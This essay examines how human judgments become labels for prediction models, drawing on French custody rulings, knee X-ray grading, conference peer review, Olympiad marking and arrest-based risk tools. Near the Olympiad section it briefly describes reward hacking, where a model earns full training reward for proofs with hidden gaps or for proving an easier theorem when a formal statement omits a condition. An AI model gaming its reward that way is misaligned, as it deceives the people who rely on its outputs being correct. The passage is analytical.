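Zambrano tested whether a model predicts a judge better if it learns only from that judge's past rulings. He used 18,937 rulings, one per child, from 10,306 cases in which French courts of appeal decided where children should live after their parents separate. He chose this area because the French Civil Code lists things a judge may consider, such as the child's wishes, but doesn't rank them. French law makes it a crime to reuse judges' names to analyse or predict their behaviour, so he replaced each name with an ordinary French word.

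A language model extracted 31 features of each case from the judgments. Zambrano then trained models to predict whether the outcome would be residence with the mother, residence with the father, or shared residence. He trained separate "specialist" models for each of the 13 judges with more than 300 rulings, and pooled models on the 11,975 rulings by the other judges. He held back 20% of each group for testing, used three standard algorithms, and ran each one twice with different ways of balancing the outcomes.

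He scored the models by macro-F1, the unweighted average of the F1 scores for the three outcomes, so a rare outcome counts as much as a common one. F1 is 2 × precision × recall/(precision + recall), where *precision* is the share of the model's predictions of an outcome that are correct and *recall* is the share of actual cases with that outcome that the model finds. The best specialist scored 92.85% and the best pooled model 82.63%.

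These two scores come from different algorithms and different test cases. The pooled model's score covers 2,376 rulings, while the specialist's covers 63 rulings by a single judge, whom Zambrano calls Orillon. The specialist got 60 of the 63 right. In all three mistakes, it predicted shared residence for a child who lived with their mother. Only seven children in the test set had shared residence, so these mistakes cut precision for that outcome to 70% and its F1 to 82.4%. A third of the headline score therefore depends on seven children. In the second run, the same algorithm got 57 of the 63 right, and its score fell to 86.54%.

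Picking the best specialist also favours the specialists, because there were 78 specialist scores to choose from and only six pooled ones. If thirteen models all had a true accuracy of 87% and each was tested on 63 rulings, luck alone would raise the best score to about 94%, close to the 95% that the Orillon model achieved.

A fairer comparison gives both models the same test cases. Zambrano reports these scores too, for the second run:

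| Algorithm | Judges whose own specialist beat the pooled model | Specialists' average lead (F1 points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 13 of 13 | 5.3 |
| XGBoost | 9 of 13 | 2.9 |
| Support vector classifier | 9 of 13 | 5.8 |

The specialists still score higher with far less training data, but their average lead is between 3 and 6 points rather than 10. On Orillon's cases, the pooled support vector model beat the specialist, 88.59% to 86.54%.

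Zambrano also tested each specialist on other judges' cases. If judges were interchangeable, the scores should change little. The average random-forest specialist scored 84.6% on its own judge's cases and 78.5% on those of the other twelve. Zambrano takes the drop as evidence that judges follow individual patterns. But there were exceptions, such as a model trained on a judge in Besançon, in eastern France, which scored 83.14% on that judge's cases and 92.14% on those of a judge on Réunion, an island in the Indian Ocean.

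Where and when each judge sat could explain at least part of the drop. Most of the thirteen judges sat at only one court, so a model trained on one judge's decisions also learns about one region's families, lawyers and local practice over a few years. In the random-forest results, specialists lost about 6 points on average when tested on a judge from a different court and about 4 when the two judges had sat at the same court. This is weak evidence, because only 12 of the 156 pairings were within the same court, but it suggests that some of the apparent differences between judges are differences between courts.

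The judges may also have received different kinds of cases. One judge in Lyon placed 75% of children with their mothers, and Orillon, in the same city, placed 65%. These figures can't show whether the two would have disagreed about the same family. Zambrano describes a study of asylum decisions in which Barale, Rovatsos and Bhuta found that claims from vulnerable groups went disproportionately to judges who rarely granted asylum. In such a system, the judge's identity would help a model predict outcomes even if part of the difference between judges came from how cases were assigned.

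Siblings are another problem because they usually share the same parents, facts and result, and Zambrano does not mention keeping them on the same side of the split between training and test data. In a family with two children, a random 80/20 split leaves a test child's sibling in the training data about 80% of the time. This would help a specialist on its own judge's cases, but it wouldn't help the specialist on other judges' cases or the pooled model on that judge's cases. The specialist could therefore beat the pooled model on its own judge's cases and be less accurate on other judges' cases, even if every judge ruled in the same way.

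Most of the models' skill came from what the families asked for. When Zambrano removed the parents' requests and the child's stated preferences, the pooled random forest's F1 fell from 0.79 to 0.61. Removing the features for abuse, neglect, addiction and similar problems didn't lower it. French civil judges may rule only on what the parties request, so a father who doesn't ask for his child to live with him is unlikely to get that result from any judge. A model can learn this without learning much about how judges weigh a contested case.

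Zambrano also cites an experiment in which Medvedeva, Vols and Wieling predicted outcomes at the European Court of Human Rights with 65% accuracy from the judges' surnames alone. This is well above chance, but the surnames help to reveal which country is being sued, because the judge elected for that country normally sits on the case, and some countries lose far more often than others.

A better test would use judges at the same court who receive cases at random, and keep each family's children together. It would also train a model on all the judges' rulings twice, once with the judges' identities as an input and once without, and the difference between the two versions would measure what knowing the judge adds. Until someone runs this test, Zambrano's results support the modest claim that a few hundred rulings from one judge, court and period can predict that judge's later cases a little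 better than thousands of rulings from elsewhere.

### Facts written after the decision

A court can also influence the model's input. Judges write the statement of facts in a judgment after deciding, or mostly deciding, the case. They may leave out details that turned out not to matter and dwell on those that support the result. The input then contains clues to the ruling, and the model can assign a high probability to one outcome in a case that could have gone either way the day before judgment.

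The French Cour de cassation, the country's highest court for civil and criminal cases, is an extreme example. Researchers have reported accuracies of 97% and above in predicting its decisions from their text. Zambrano points out that the court introduces the appellant's argument with "alors selon le moyen que" when it is going to reject the appeal and "alors que" when it is going to allow it, so a program could do well by checking for the words "selon le moyen".

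*Automatic Judgement Forecasting for Pending Applications*, by Medvedeva, Üstun and colleagues, distinguishes *classifying* a judgment, where the input was written after the decision, from *forecasting* it, where the input was written before. *Promises and pitfalls of artificial intelligence for legal applications* (Kapoor, Henderson and Narayanan, 2024) cites a review by Medvedeva and McBride of 171 papers that claimed to predict court decisions. By a similar standard, only 12 of them (7%) did so, and their models were much less accurate than those in the other papers.

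Documents from the European Court of Human Rights allow a direct comparison of the two tasks. Before the Court examines the merits of some applications, it sends the government concerned questions and a summary of the facts as the applicant describes them. It publishes these documents, often years before judgment. Medvedeva and colleagues trained one set of models on the early summaries and another on the facts sections of the final decisions in the same cases, and found forecasting from the early summaries much harder. But the summaries lack the government's account and were also written before the outcome was known, so the difference in performance doesn't isolate the effect of either factor.

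They also describe an American study that tried to predict whether the bar association would investigate complaints about lawyers' misconduct. The best F1 score was 0.52 using only the text of the complaint, and 0.70 with the codes that the association's intake staff had assigned to the allegations. The codes existed before the final decision, so using them is legitimate forecasting. But part of the gain may come from detecting the staff's first impression of the case and predicting that the final decision will match it.

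*Legal Fact Prediction* (Liu, Tong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether language models could predict if a court would fully support, partly support or reject each of the plaintiff's claims in 657 Chinese civil cases. GPT-4o correctly predicted the outcome of 50.67% of claims from the evidence that the parties had submitted, and 55.77% from the facts that the judge had found. Claude 3.5 went from 50.80% to 56.44%. When models predicted the judge's findings first and then the outcome, the general-purpose models recovered, on average, 38.5% of the accuracy they lost by not having the real findings.

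These gaps may understate the real ones, because Liu and colleagues also took their descriptions of the evidence from the written judgments, and they dropped cases where the judge had described the evidence too vaguely. Someone preparing for trial would have a messier file than these descriptions.

One of their cases shows why a judge's findings are useful to a model. A landlord sued a restaurant owner for 142,082 yuan, mostly unpaid rent and penalties. The tenant offered evidence that he had left on 31 May, and the landlord offered evidence that he was still there on 7 July. The judge found that he had not left before 7 July and ordered the tenant to pay 35,752 yuan. The order is a constitutive ruling, but the finding about the date is evidential and could be wrong. A model that receives the finding as a "fact" no longer has to predict whom the judge will believe, which may be the hardest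 part of the case.

### Looking for giveaway phrases

Researchers usually can't get documents written before the judgment, so it matters whether they can clean the ones they have. Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction*, using decisions of the UK Employment Tribunal, which hears disputes between workers and employers. They split 13,253 judgments into 33,158 individual claims, such as unfair dismissal or age discrimination, and labelled each a win, a loss or something else. A language model labelled the 32,030 training claims, and a human expert read the full judgments to label the 1,128 test claims.

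The prediction models saw only a short description of the claim and a summary of the facts. A language model had written the summaries after being told to leave out the outcome, but in 289 of the test claims, about a quarter, at least one of two human reviewers found language that gave away the result.

The best model reached a macro-F1 of about 62 out of 100. Always answering "loss" would score about 22 with the dataset's mix of outcomes. Two law PhD students who specialised in employment law saw the same descriptions and summaries, and scored about 51. The model could have outscored them without understanding employment law better, because it had learned from thousands of labelled claims how often each kind succeeds. DeepSeek, a language model given no labelled examples, scored 47. Nearly all the trained models also did better on the claims where reviewers had found giveaway language.

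To find out which words were responsible, Watson and colleagues took a model that represents each text by its three-word phrases. They had DeepSeek sort its 5,000 phrases by whether they revealed the outcome, and it marked 200, or 4%. They then ran three experiments:

| Experiment | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Original model with all 5,000 phrases | 62.27 |
| Model trained only on the 200 marked phrases | 56.07 |
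| Original model, with the 200 phrases hidden from the test texts | 60.85 |
| New model trained without the 200 phrases | 61.62 |

Sceptics of legal judgment prediction can point out that a model given only 200 suspect phrases scored 56.07, which still beat the law students. Beating experts on this kind of text is therefore poor evidence of legal skill. The drop to 60.85 also confirms that the original model relied on some of these phrases.

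Defenders can point to the score of 61.62. A model that never saw the phrases scored only 0.65 points below the original, a difference equivalent to a handful of the 1,128 test claims. Watson and colleagues conclude that published judgments are still usable if researchers check them for leaks.

Both readings depend on whether DeepSeek marked the right phrases. A law professor and a law PhD candidate independently checked 30 of the 5,000 and agreed with each other on 73% of them. DeepSeek agreed with the candidate on 67% and with the professor on 53%, little better than a coin toss. One marked phrase was "unauthorised deduction from". A tribunal might write this when it upholds a claim, but a worker who hasn't been paid might also write it on the claim form, because it is the ordinary name for that kind of claim. If many of the 200 phrases are like this, some of the 56.07 reflects legitimate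 information about what the worker was claiming.

The marking could also have missed leaks, which would weaken the defenders' case. Hiding 200 phrases leaves text that the tribunal wrote after reaching its decision. If a tribunal describes a worker's lateness at length because it has decided that her dismissal was fair, the retrained model could use that choice of facts to infer the result, even if no single phrase reveals it. The model's score shows that it can do without the hidden phrases, but not that it could have predicted the result before the hearing. To show that, researchers would need the forms that workers and employers file at the start, which remain largely inaccessible.

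Language models add another possible leak, which Watson and colleagues also acknowledge. A model's original training data may have included the judgment or a news report about it, and removing phrases from the input would not remove what the model learned from either.

### Giving a model and judges the same case

Another approach is to write a new case and give it to both judges and a model, so that the outcome can't have leaked and case mix doesn't differ. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o a simulated appeal in a war-crimes case that earlier researchers had given to US federal judges. The versions varied in how sympathetically they described the defendant and in whether the lower court's decision followed precedent. GPT-4o's decisions depended strongly on precedent and not on sympathy. The judges showed the opposite pattern, while law students in the same experiment resembled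 GPT-4o. Posner and Saran tried to prompt the model to decide more like the judges, but did not succeed.

GPT-4o predicted these judges poorly, but it was arguably more faithful to the law than they were. If a developer trained it on the judges' decisions with a proper scoring rule, the training would reward it for giving some weight to sympathy and less to precedent. Whether that would be an improvement depends on whether sympathy should count, and the judges' decisions can't settle that. The judges may have been responding to something that precedent ought to accommodate, or they may have been biased.

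Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, explain why comparisons of this kind are hard to interpret. They review research on tools that predict whether defendants will reoffend or miss a court date. These events are a fairly clear benchmark, though bail decisions affect who is free to reoffend. The legal correctness of an opinion is much harder to measure. In a courtroom, a judge may notice remorse that isn't in the file, but may also be swayed by tiredness or a defendant's manner. Experiments that use written case studies remove most of these influences, both helpful and harmful, so a model that matches judges in such an experiment might not match them in court.

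### Advising a litigant and deciding a case

Predicting the judge is the right aim for someone who has to appear before one. Suppose a worker has a claim worth £20,000 and a hearing would cost her £3,000. If claims like hers succeed half the time, going ahead is worth £7,000 on average. If the judge assigned to her case allows only 30% of such claims, going ahead is worth £3,000, and she should accept an offer of £5,000. This calculation is the same whether or not the judge is right about the law. Holmes described the lawyer's job as predicting what courts will do, and for that job a good ruling predictor would serve the client better than an accurate account of what the law requires.

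The adviser needs a model that works with the documents available when the client has to choose, so a score obtained from finished judgments is little help. COHUBICOL, a research project on law and computing, similarly notes that JURI SAYS, which forecasts decisions of the European Court of Human Rights, uses only part of the information that the judges considered. COHUBICOL also warns that lawyers who rely on such predictions may base their strategy on something other than the legal merits. This may help a single client, but if many lawyers do it, they may stop presenting a judge with arguments that the judge has tended to reject, even when they are correct.

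Kapoor and colleagues would allow a well-tested system to warn lawyers about common errors in their briefs, because a lawyer can ignore the warning. They would not allow such a system to decide cases or give final recommendations to the people who do. One reason is that the systems aren't accurate enough, but better accuracy wouldn't solve the problem. A judge who followed a perfect model of himself would rule as he was going to anyway, even when he was about to make a mistake. Hart argued that a prediction of how a judge will rule gives the judge no reason to rule that way.

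A pooled model would instead push each judge towards the average of the others. Zambrano notes that much of the research treats this uniformity as if it were the correct application of the law. Uniformity would at least make a family's outcome depend less on which judge it gets. But if most judges in the training data undervalued a certain kind of evidence, the model would recommend the same error to the few who had weighed it properly.

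## Expert panels and committees as the source of labels

A developer can send the same X-ray to as many doctors as the budget allows, whereas a court usually hears a case only once. Medical researchers call the agreed answer the *reference standard*. Typically, two or more readers grade each image without seeing one another's answers. If they disagree, they may take a majority vote, discuss the image until they agree, or leave the decision to a senior doctor.

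The rule for combining readers' judgments affects how many labels are correct. Suppose each reader is right about 80% of images and their mistakes are independent. One reader then produces 80% correct labels, and a majority of three produces 89.6%. Two readers produce 92.8% if a senior doctor settles their disagreements and is right in 90% of those cases. The senior doctor never sees the 4% of images that both readers get wrong, which account for more than half of the remaining errors. If the readers tend to make the same mistakes, more errors will go unreviewed.

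Ong, Taribagil and colleagues (2025), in *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device*, show how much labelling practice varies. They reviewed 36 AI products that analyse images of the eye and are approved in Europe, Australia or the United States. Researchers had used 167 datasets to test the products' diagnostic accuracy. One grader labelled the images in 17% of these datasets, two graders in 26%, and three or more in 25%. The published studies did not give the number of graders for the remaining third. Some teams took a majority vote, some passed images round until everyone agreed, and others called in a senior clinician. Most studies gave the graders' profession, but many described their experience only with words like "trained" or "expert".

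In most of these datasets, the graders examined the same image that the product analyzed. If a photograph doesn't show the disease, both will probably miss it, and the product will be scored as correct. A minority of studies avoided this by using a fuller eye examination or a more thorough set of photographs as the reference.

In *Machine learning for healthcare that matters*, Balagopalan, Baldini and colleagues (2024) argue that treating clinicians' assessments as the truth makes their current performance a ceiling. A model may become more accurate than its graders, but the test can't show this, because finding a disease that the panel missed counts as an error.

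### Radiologists' grades and patients' pain

Researchers need a second measure of the same cases to learn what a panel's labels omit. Emma Pierson and colleagues had one for knee osteoarthritis and published their results in 2021.

Radiologists grade knee osteoarthritis on the Kellgren–Lawrence scale, from 0 to 4. They look for a narrowed gap between the bones, bony spurs, and hardened bone beneath the cartilage. The scale's inventors developed it in the 1950s in white British populations. In the United States, Black patients report more knee pain than white patients with the same grade. One explanation is that something outside the knee, such as stress, makes their pain worse. Another is that their knees have damage that the grade doesn't capture.

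Pierson and colleagues used X-rays of 4,172 people from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, an American study of people who had the disease or were at high risk of it. The participants had also filled in a questionnaire about pain in each knee during everyday movements, scored from 0 to 100, with lower scores meaning more pain. The researchers trained a neural network to predict this score from the X-ray. As a secondary task, the network learned to predict the radiologists' grade and 18 other features they had recorded, which helped it pick up medically relevant patterns. The researchers set aside 1,295 patients for the final test and did not analyse these patients' data until they had fixed the training procedure.

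They then measured the gap in average pain between groups of patients, first without any adjustment and then among patients with equally severe disease. They did this once with the radiologists' grade as the measure of severity and once with the network's prediction:

| Groups compared | Gap in pain score | Gap after adjusting for the grade | Gap after adjusting for the network's prediction | Share explained by the grade | Share explained by the network |
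|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black and other patients | 10.6 | 9.7 | 6.1 | 9% | 43% |
| Lower and higher income | 4.2 | 3.5 | 2.9 | 16% | 32% |
| Without and with a college degree | 5.3 | 4.9 | 3.7 | 8% | 30% |

The network explained 4.7 times as much of the racial gap as the grade did. The 95% confidence intervals for the share each explained are wide, at 3% to 16% for the grade and 33% to 56% for the network, but they don't overlap.

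The network's predictions differed from the radiologists' grades in more than their finer scale. When Pierson and colleagues sorted the predictions into five bands of the same sizes as the five grades, the bands matched the grades for only 49% of knees, but they still explained more of the variation in pain than the grades did (15% against 10%).

The racial makeup of the training data also affected the result. When the training set had no Black patients, the network explained 2.3 times as much of the racial gap as the grade did. When training sets of the same size included Black patients, it explained 4.9 times as much on average.

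The choice of measure could also affect who gets surgery. Pierson and colleagues simulated a rule that makes a knee potentially eligible for replacement if it has both severe pain and severe disease. Using the network's bands instead of the grade raised the eligible share of Black patients' knees from 11% to 22%, although the total number of knees classed as severely diseased stayed the same.

As a check on their method, the researchers trained the same type of network to predict the radiologists' grade instead of pain. It explained 87% of the variation in the grade, while the pain network explained only 16% of the variation in pain. A model that closely reproduces the grade also reproduces its failure to explain why some patients hurt more than others, so a developer who compared only these two scores would wrongly conclude that the grade network was far better.

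This is strong evidence that the choice of label changes what a model learns, because the X-rays contained information about pain that the radiologists' grade left out. The radiologists may still have graded accurately, since the scale describes visible damage to the joint and a very painful knee can correctly receive a grade of 1. The mistake is to use the grade as a proxy label for the physical causes of pain.

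### Reported pain as a label

A pain score is also a human report, although a slide presenting this research on the National Academies website concludes that "algorithms should learn from nature, not humans". Two people with identical knees may answer the questionnaire differently because of stress, other illnesses or how they cope with pain, and nobody can check their answers against a direct measurement. Pain scores are closer to what patients want treated, but less reliable as evidence of what is wrong inside the joint.

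Pierson's co-author Jure Leskovec said in Stanford HAI's *A Better Measuring Stick* (2021) that "the pain is in the knee". The study supports a weaker claim, because an X-ray may contain clues to a person's weight, age or working life, and a network could use these clues to predict pain that has other causes. Pierson and colleagues tested for this by adjusting for race, income, education, body mass index, the place where the X-ray was taken and other factors, and the network's predictions remained informative. These adjustments rule out many alternative explanations, but only those involving factors the researchers had measured. Grote and Keeling (2022), in *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning*, point out that the researchers assume causes inside the knee without giving a causal explanation. The researchers said they could not tell which features of the knee the network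 used.

*Artificial stupidity or logimorphism* describes how Hill and colleagues trained a network to predict from knee X-rays alone, with moderate accuracy, which patients avoided refried beans. Knees don't determine whether people avoid beans, so the network must have relied on something in the images that happened to correlate with avoiding them.

Hill, Byrum and colleagues had earlier obtained a result similar to Pierson's on predicting pain. In *An Algorithmic Approach to Understanding Osteoarthritic Knee Pain* (2023), their own network explained 14% of the variation in pain scores. Among knees with a grade of 0, it identified 404 of the 710 that were painful, but in a similar test across all grades, it also wrongly flagged 39% of the knees without that much pain. The study used the same Osteoarthritis Initiative patients and did not examine racial gaps, so it confirms that X-rays help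 to predict pain but not that they explain the disparity.

Hill and colleagues' results for severe pain show that high accuracy can mean little. Their network was about 95.5% accurate at predicting whether a knee scored below 50, but it found only 4 of the 472 knees that did. A program that always answered "no" would have been slightly more accurate.

Newer data from another hospital system are consistent with Pierson's account but don't test her network. In *Racial disparities in pain and total knee arthroplasty across knee osteoarthritis phenotypes*, Alkhatatbeh, Alkhatatbeh and colleagues (2026) sorted 20,030 patients in Atlanta's Emory health system into three groups by X-ray grade, pain and other illnesses. One group had much more pain than their grades would suggest. Black patients made up 54% of that group, compared with 29% of the group with the most joint damage. Patients in the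 high-pain group also had knee replacements at a lower rate than those in the high-damage group, even after adjustment for grade, pain, age, sex and race. The data don't show where their pain came from or whether surgery would have relieved it.

The X-ray grades in the Emory dataset came from a neural network rather than a radiologist, so researchers are now measuring disparities against a model's imitation of a panel's grades. Developers continue to build such models. *Knee-xRAI* (2026) measures the three signs of damage separately so that doctors can see the reasons for a grade. This makes mistakes in applying the scale easier to find, but the target is still the Kellgren–Lawrence grade.

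Replies to Pierson's study have mostly treated it as a model. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* uses it as an example of a "corrective discontinuity", where researchers improve a measure by breaking with an earlier one. Balagopalan and colleagues go further and say that the network "eliminated" racial disparities in X-ray assessment, but more than half of the racial gap in pain remained. These studies also haven't shown that patients do better when doctors use the network. Showing that would require a trial in which only some doctors saw its predictions and researchers compared patients' pain and function after treatment.

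### Two committees and the same papers

Scientific conferences also use panels. Several reviewers read each submission, and a more senior member of the committee recommends whether to accept it. The conference's decision is what makes a paper accepted, but people also treat acceptance as evidence that the paper is good, and there is no separate measure of quality, like a pain score, to compare it with.

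NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, has twice measured how much a paper's acceptance depends on which committee reviews it. In 2014 its organisers sent 166 submissions to two independent committees, which disagreed about 43 (26%). In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021), Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, who ran the experiment, estimated that half of the variation in reviewers' scores was subjective. The scores correlated with later citations among rejected papers but not among accepted ones. They concluded that the process was good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones. However, citations are a rough measure of quality and partly reflect fashion.

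The conference repeated the experiment in 2021 with about 10% of its submissions. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) report in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* that the committees disagreed on 23% of papers, and that about half of the list of accepted papers would have changed if the conference had rerun the review.

These two figures are consistent because both committees reject most papers. If each committee accepts 23% of papers and they disagree on 23%, then both accept 11.5% and both reject 65.5%. A paper accepted by one committee therefore has a 50% chance of being accepted by the other. If each committee chose its 23% at random, they would disagree on about 35% of papers.

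Suppose a developer trains a model to predict the first committee's decisions. Using the second committee's decisions as the predictions would give 77% accuracy, but so would predicting that every paper will be rejected. An accuracy of 80% might therefore be impressive for this task, and a developer who sees 95% should check for data leakage.

The same figures imply a lower limit on the expected Brier score. Let a be the probability that a randomly chosen committee would accept a particular paper. Two independent committees disagree about that paper with probability 2a(1 − a). If they disagree on 23% of papers overall, the average of a(1 − a) is 0.115. This is the best expected Brier score for a model that reads only the paper, even if it knows a exactly. Forecasting 0.23 for every paper would score 0.177. A model that also knew who the reviewers were might beat 0.115, but only by learning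 about the reviewers.

### AI-written papers

Disagreement between committees also affects how to interpret an AI-written paper passing peer review. In 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI submitted three papers by its AI Scientist-v2 system to a workshop at ICLR, another machine-learning conference. The organisers had agreed to the test, and the reviewers knew that some submissions might be AI-generated but not which ones. One paper received scores of 6, 7 and 6, high enough for acceptance, and the company withdrew it as planned.

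The workshop's reviewers, not Sakana, graded the papers. But Sakana's staff had chosen the three papers from a larger number that the system had written, and workshops accept a much larger share of submissions than main conferences do. Submitting more papers also raises the chance that at least one is accepted. If a committee has a 20% chance of accepting a certain kind of weak paper, someone who submits three has a 49% chance of at least one acceptance, and someone who submits ten has an 89% chance. The useful measure is the acceptance rate across all AI-written submissions, compared with the rate for human papers at the same venue.

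Later in 2025 the start-up Intology announced that ACL, a leading conference on language processing, had accepted a paper by Intology's system Zochi for the main proceedings. That is a harder test than a workshop, though it is still one paper. Pangram Labs, which makes software for detecting AI-generated text, estimated that 21% of the reviews for ICLR's 2026 conference were written entirely by AI. If that is roughly right, some of the approval that AI-written papers receive may come from other AI systems.

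### When a committee's standard moves

The programme committee of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, says in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Until recently, a paper that solved an important problem was good evidence that its authors understood the solution, but the committee no longer assumes this.

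The committee has therefore adopted experimental rules for 2027. Authors may submit at most five papers, each with a video of an author explaining the work. Submissions are public and show the authors' names. Authors and reviewers may use AI. In November 2026 the conference's public list showed 1,665 submissions, compared with about 800 for earlier editions.

The label "accepted at STOC" will mean something different after this change, though it will look the same in a dataset. A model trained on earlier decisions would have learned that solving a famous problem makes acceptance very likely, but nothing about how well an author explains a proof on video, because earlier committees didn't ask for videos. The acceptance rate may also change. If the conference accepted 200 papers each time, for example, the rate would fall from 25% to 12%.

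More data from earlier years can't correct this, and a test set from those years won't reveal it. Developers can record which rules applied to each decision and test the model on decisions made under the newest rules, but they have to wait until the committee has made some. The STOC committee announced its change, but when reviewers gradually become harder to impress, there may be no date at which to divide the data.

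### Olympiad markers and proof checkers

The International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, has a clearer standard than a conference. Each of its six problems is worth seven points, and markers follow an agreed scheme for awarding partial credit. But people still have to read the proofs, so the score can depend on who reads them.

In 2025 Google DeepMind and OpenAI each reported a score of 35 out of 42 for their models. The Olympiad's own coordinators marked Google DeepMind's solutions, using the same criteria as for the students. OpenAI had three former medallists mark its solutions separately and then agree on the final scores. Both groups were well qualified, but only the coordinators were independent of the company whose model they were marking. In July 2026, according to AFP, the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu announced that their systems had achieved perfect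 scores in that year's contest. Comparing these self-reported scores with the 2025 results requires knowing who marked them.

When an author writes a proof in a formal language such as Lean, a program can check that each step follows from the axioms and earlier steps, so no grader has to decide whether the proof is correct. The result doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or how persuasive it sounds. In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a central conjecture about how long certain logic problems take to solve, and the refutation came with a Lean proof.

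The two methods can also work together. In 2024 Google DeepMind's AlphaProof solved three Olympiad problems with proofs verified in Lean, and a second system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved a fourth. The mathematicians Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers then applied the contest's marking rules and awarded the systems 28 points.

If human markers supply a model's reward during training, a proof with a well-hidden gap may score seven points, and training will make similar proofs more likely. Lean would reject the same proof, but it checks only the statement that somebody has written in its language. If that statement leaves out a condition, a model can get full reward for proving an easier theorem, and a person who knows the original problem has to notice the omission.

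## Institutional decisions that create or hide outcomes

Police forces, child welfare agencies and bail judges can affect the outcomes recorded in their data, whereas a radiologist who grades a knee X-ray doesn't change the knee. Sometimes a dataset records the institution's own act as the outcome, such as an arrest in place of an offence. In other cases, the institution's act determines which outcomes can be observed. If a judge jails a defendant before trial, nobody finds out whether the defendant would have returned to court.

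### Arrests in place of offences

*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than 60% of Americans live in places that use risk assessment tools to inform judges' decisions about defendants. The tools estimate whether a defendant will miss a court date or commit another crime. Developers have no complete record of crimes, so they train the tools on arrests. Arrest is a proxy label, a recorded quantity that stands in for the one developers want to predict.

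Arresting a man makes it true that he was arrested, but it is only evidence that he committed a crime. In the earlier notation, s is the probability that police arrest someone who offended, and f the probability that they arrest someone who didn't. If s and f were the same for everyone, the model would at least rank people correctly.

Some offenders are more likely to be arrested than others. In *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (2021), Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues found that the chance of arrest for violent offences known to police in 16 US states varied widely by place and type of offence. Whether police were more likely to arrest Black or white offenders also depended on the crime, so no single correction factor could be used to estimate offences accurately from arrests. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023), a paper on proxy labels, also cites research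 on marijuana enforcement as evidence that unequal arrest rates distort labels based on re-arrest.

### Spending in place of health

The best-measured case of a misleading proxy comes from American health care. Hospitals and insurers use risk scores to choose patients for programmes that offer extra care. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial score that predicted how much each patient's care would cost.

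The score predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients. But the health system spent roughly $1,800 less a year on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, so Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. Correcting this would have raised the Black share of patients who automatically qualified for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

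The researchers could measure the gap because they also had diagnoses and test results for the same patients. When they worked with the manufacturer on a version that predicted health as well as cost, the racial difference in chronic illness at a given score fell by 84%. Diagnoses are also an imperfect measure, because a patient who can't get to a doctor may have an unrecorded illness.

### Removal in place of maltreatment

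Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool since 2016. When somebody calls the county about possible neglect, a worker uses a score from the tool as a guide in deciding whether to "screen in" the call for investigation. Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) describes the tool's target as the probability of safety problems so serious that a judge will order the child's removal from home within two years. The first version combined more than 100 factors for each child into scores from 1 to 20, according to the department's *Allegheny Family Screening Tool, Frequently-Asked Questions* (2018).

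A removal order is a constitutive ruling, because it places the child in care whether or not the judge was right about the family. It is weaker evidence of maltreatment, because a judge may leave a neglected child at home or remove a child who would have been safe there. Without an independent record of which children were maltreated, s and f are unknown.

Critics of the tool object that its data come mostly from poor people (Associated Press, via Medical Xpress, 2022). Families who rely on public services leave more records with the county than families who pay for private ones. The story also cites a study that found that if the tool had made the decisions alone and screened in a similar share of calls, it would have recommended investigating two-thirds of the Black children reported, compared with about half of the others. This difference could reflect real differences in risk, past decisions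 by officials, or both, and data on removals can't separate them.

The county replies that the tool only advises its workers, who can override it. In NCJA's *Child Welfare and AI Debate Mirrors Criminal System's Struggle*, the department's director, Erin Dalton, says that workers shouldn't have to make about 15,000 of these decisions a year "with incredibly imperfect information". Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues found in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022) that workers reduced the gap between screening rates for Black and white children to 9 percentage points, from 20 for the algorithm alone.

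The tool's developers have also compared its scores with records that the agency doesn't control. Vaithianathan and colleagues reported in 2020 that children with high scores had more hospital visits for injuries, which is evidence that the scores reflect some real danger. But the tool screens reports of problems such as poor hygiene and inadequate housing, while a separate process handles physical and sexual abuse. Many neglected children never have an injury that needs hospital treatment, and poverty may increase injuries for reasons other than neglect.

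*Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026), a more recent study co-written by two of the developers, examines the tool's effect on racial disparities. That is a separate question from whether the label is valid, because a tool could make workers' decisions more equal and still be predicting removals, with the courts' mistakes included.

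Guerdan and colleagues describe the Oracle Test, a thought experiment by Chouldechova and colleagues that helps to separate the two questions. Someone applying the test assumes that a model predicts the label perfectly, then considers what concerns remain. With a perfect model of removals, a call worker would know whether a judge was going to remove a child, but the model would still give a low score to a neglected child whom the judge was going to leave at home.

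### How predictions influence the next labels

Suppose two areas each have 1,000 offences a year. The police have 60 officers in the east and 40 in the west, and each officer records five offences a year. The records then show 300 offences in the east and 200 in the west, and a model trained on them forecasts 50% more crime in the east. If the police allocate officers in proportion to the forecasts, they will again send 60 to the east and 40 to the west. The next year's records will match the forecasts, so testing the model against them will show no error, even though both areas have the same number of offences.

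Under that rule, the gap stays the same size, but it grows if the police move ten officers every year to the area with more recorded crime. By the fifth year, all 100 officers are in the east, and the west has no recorded crime.

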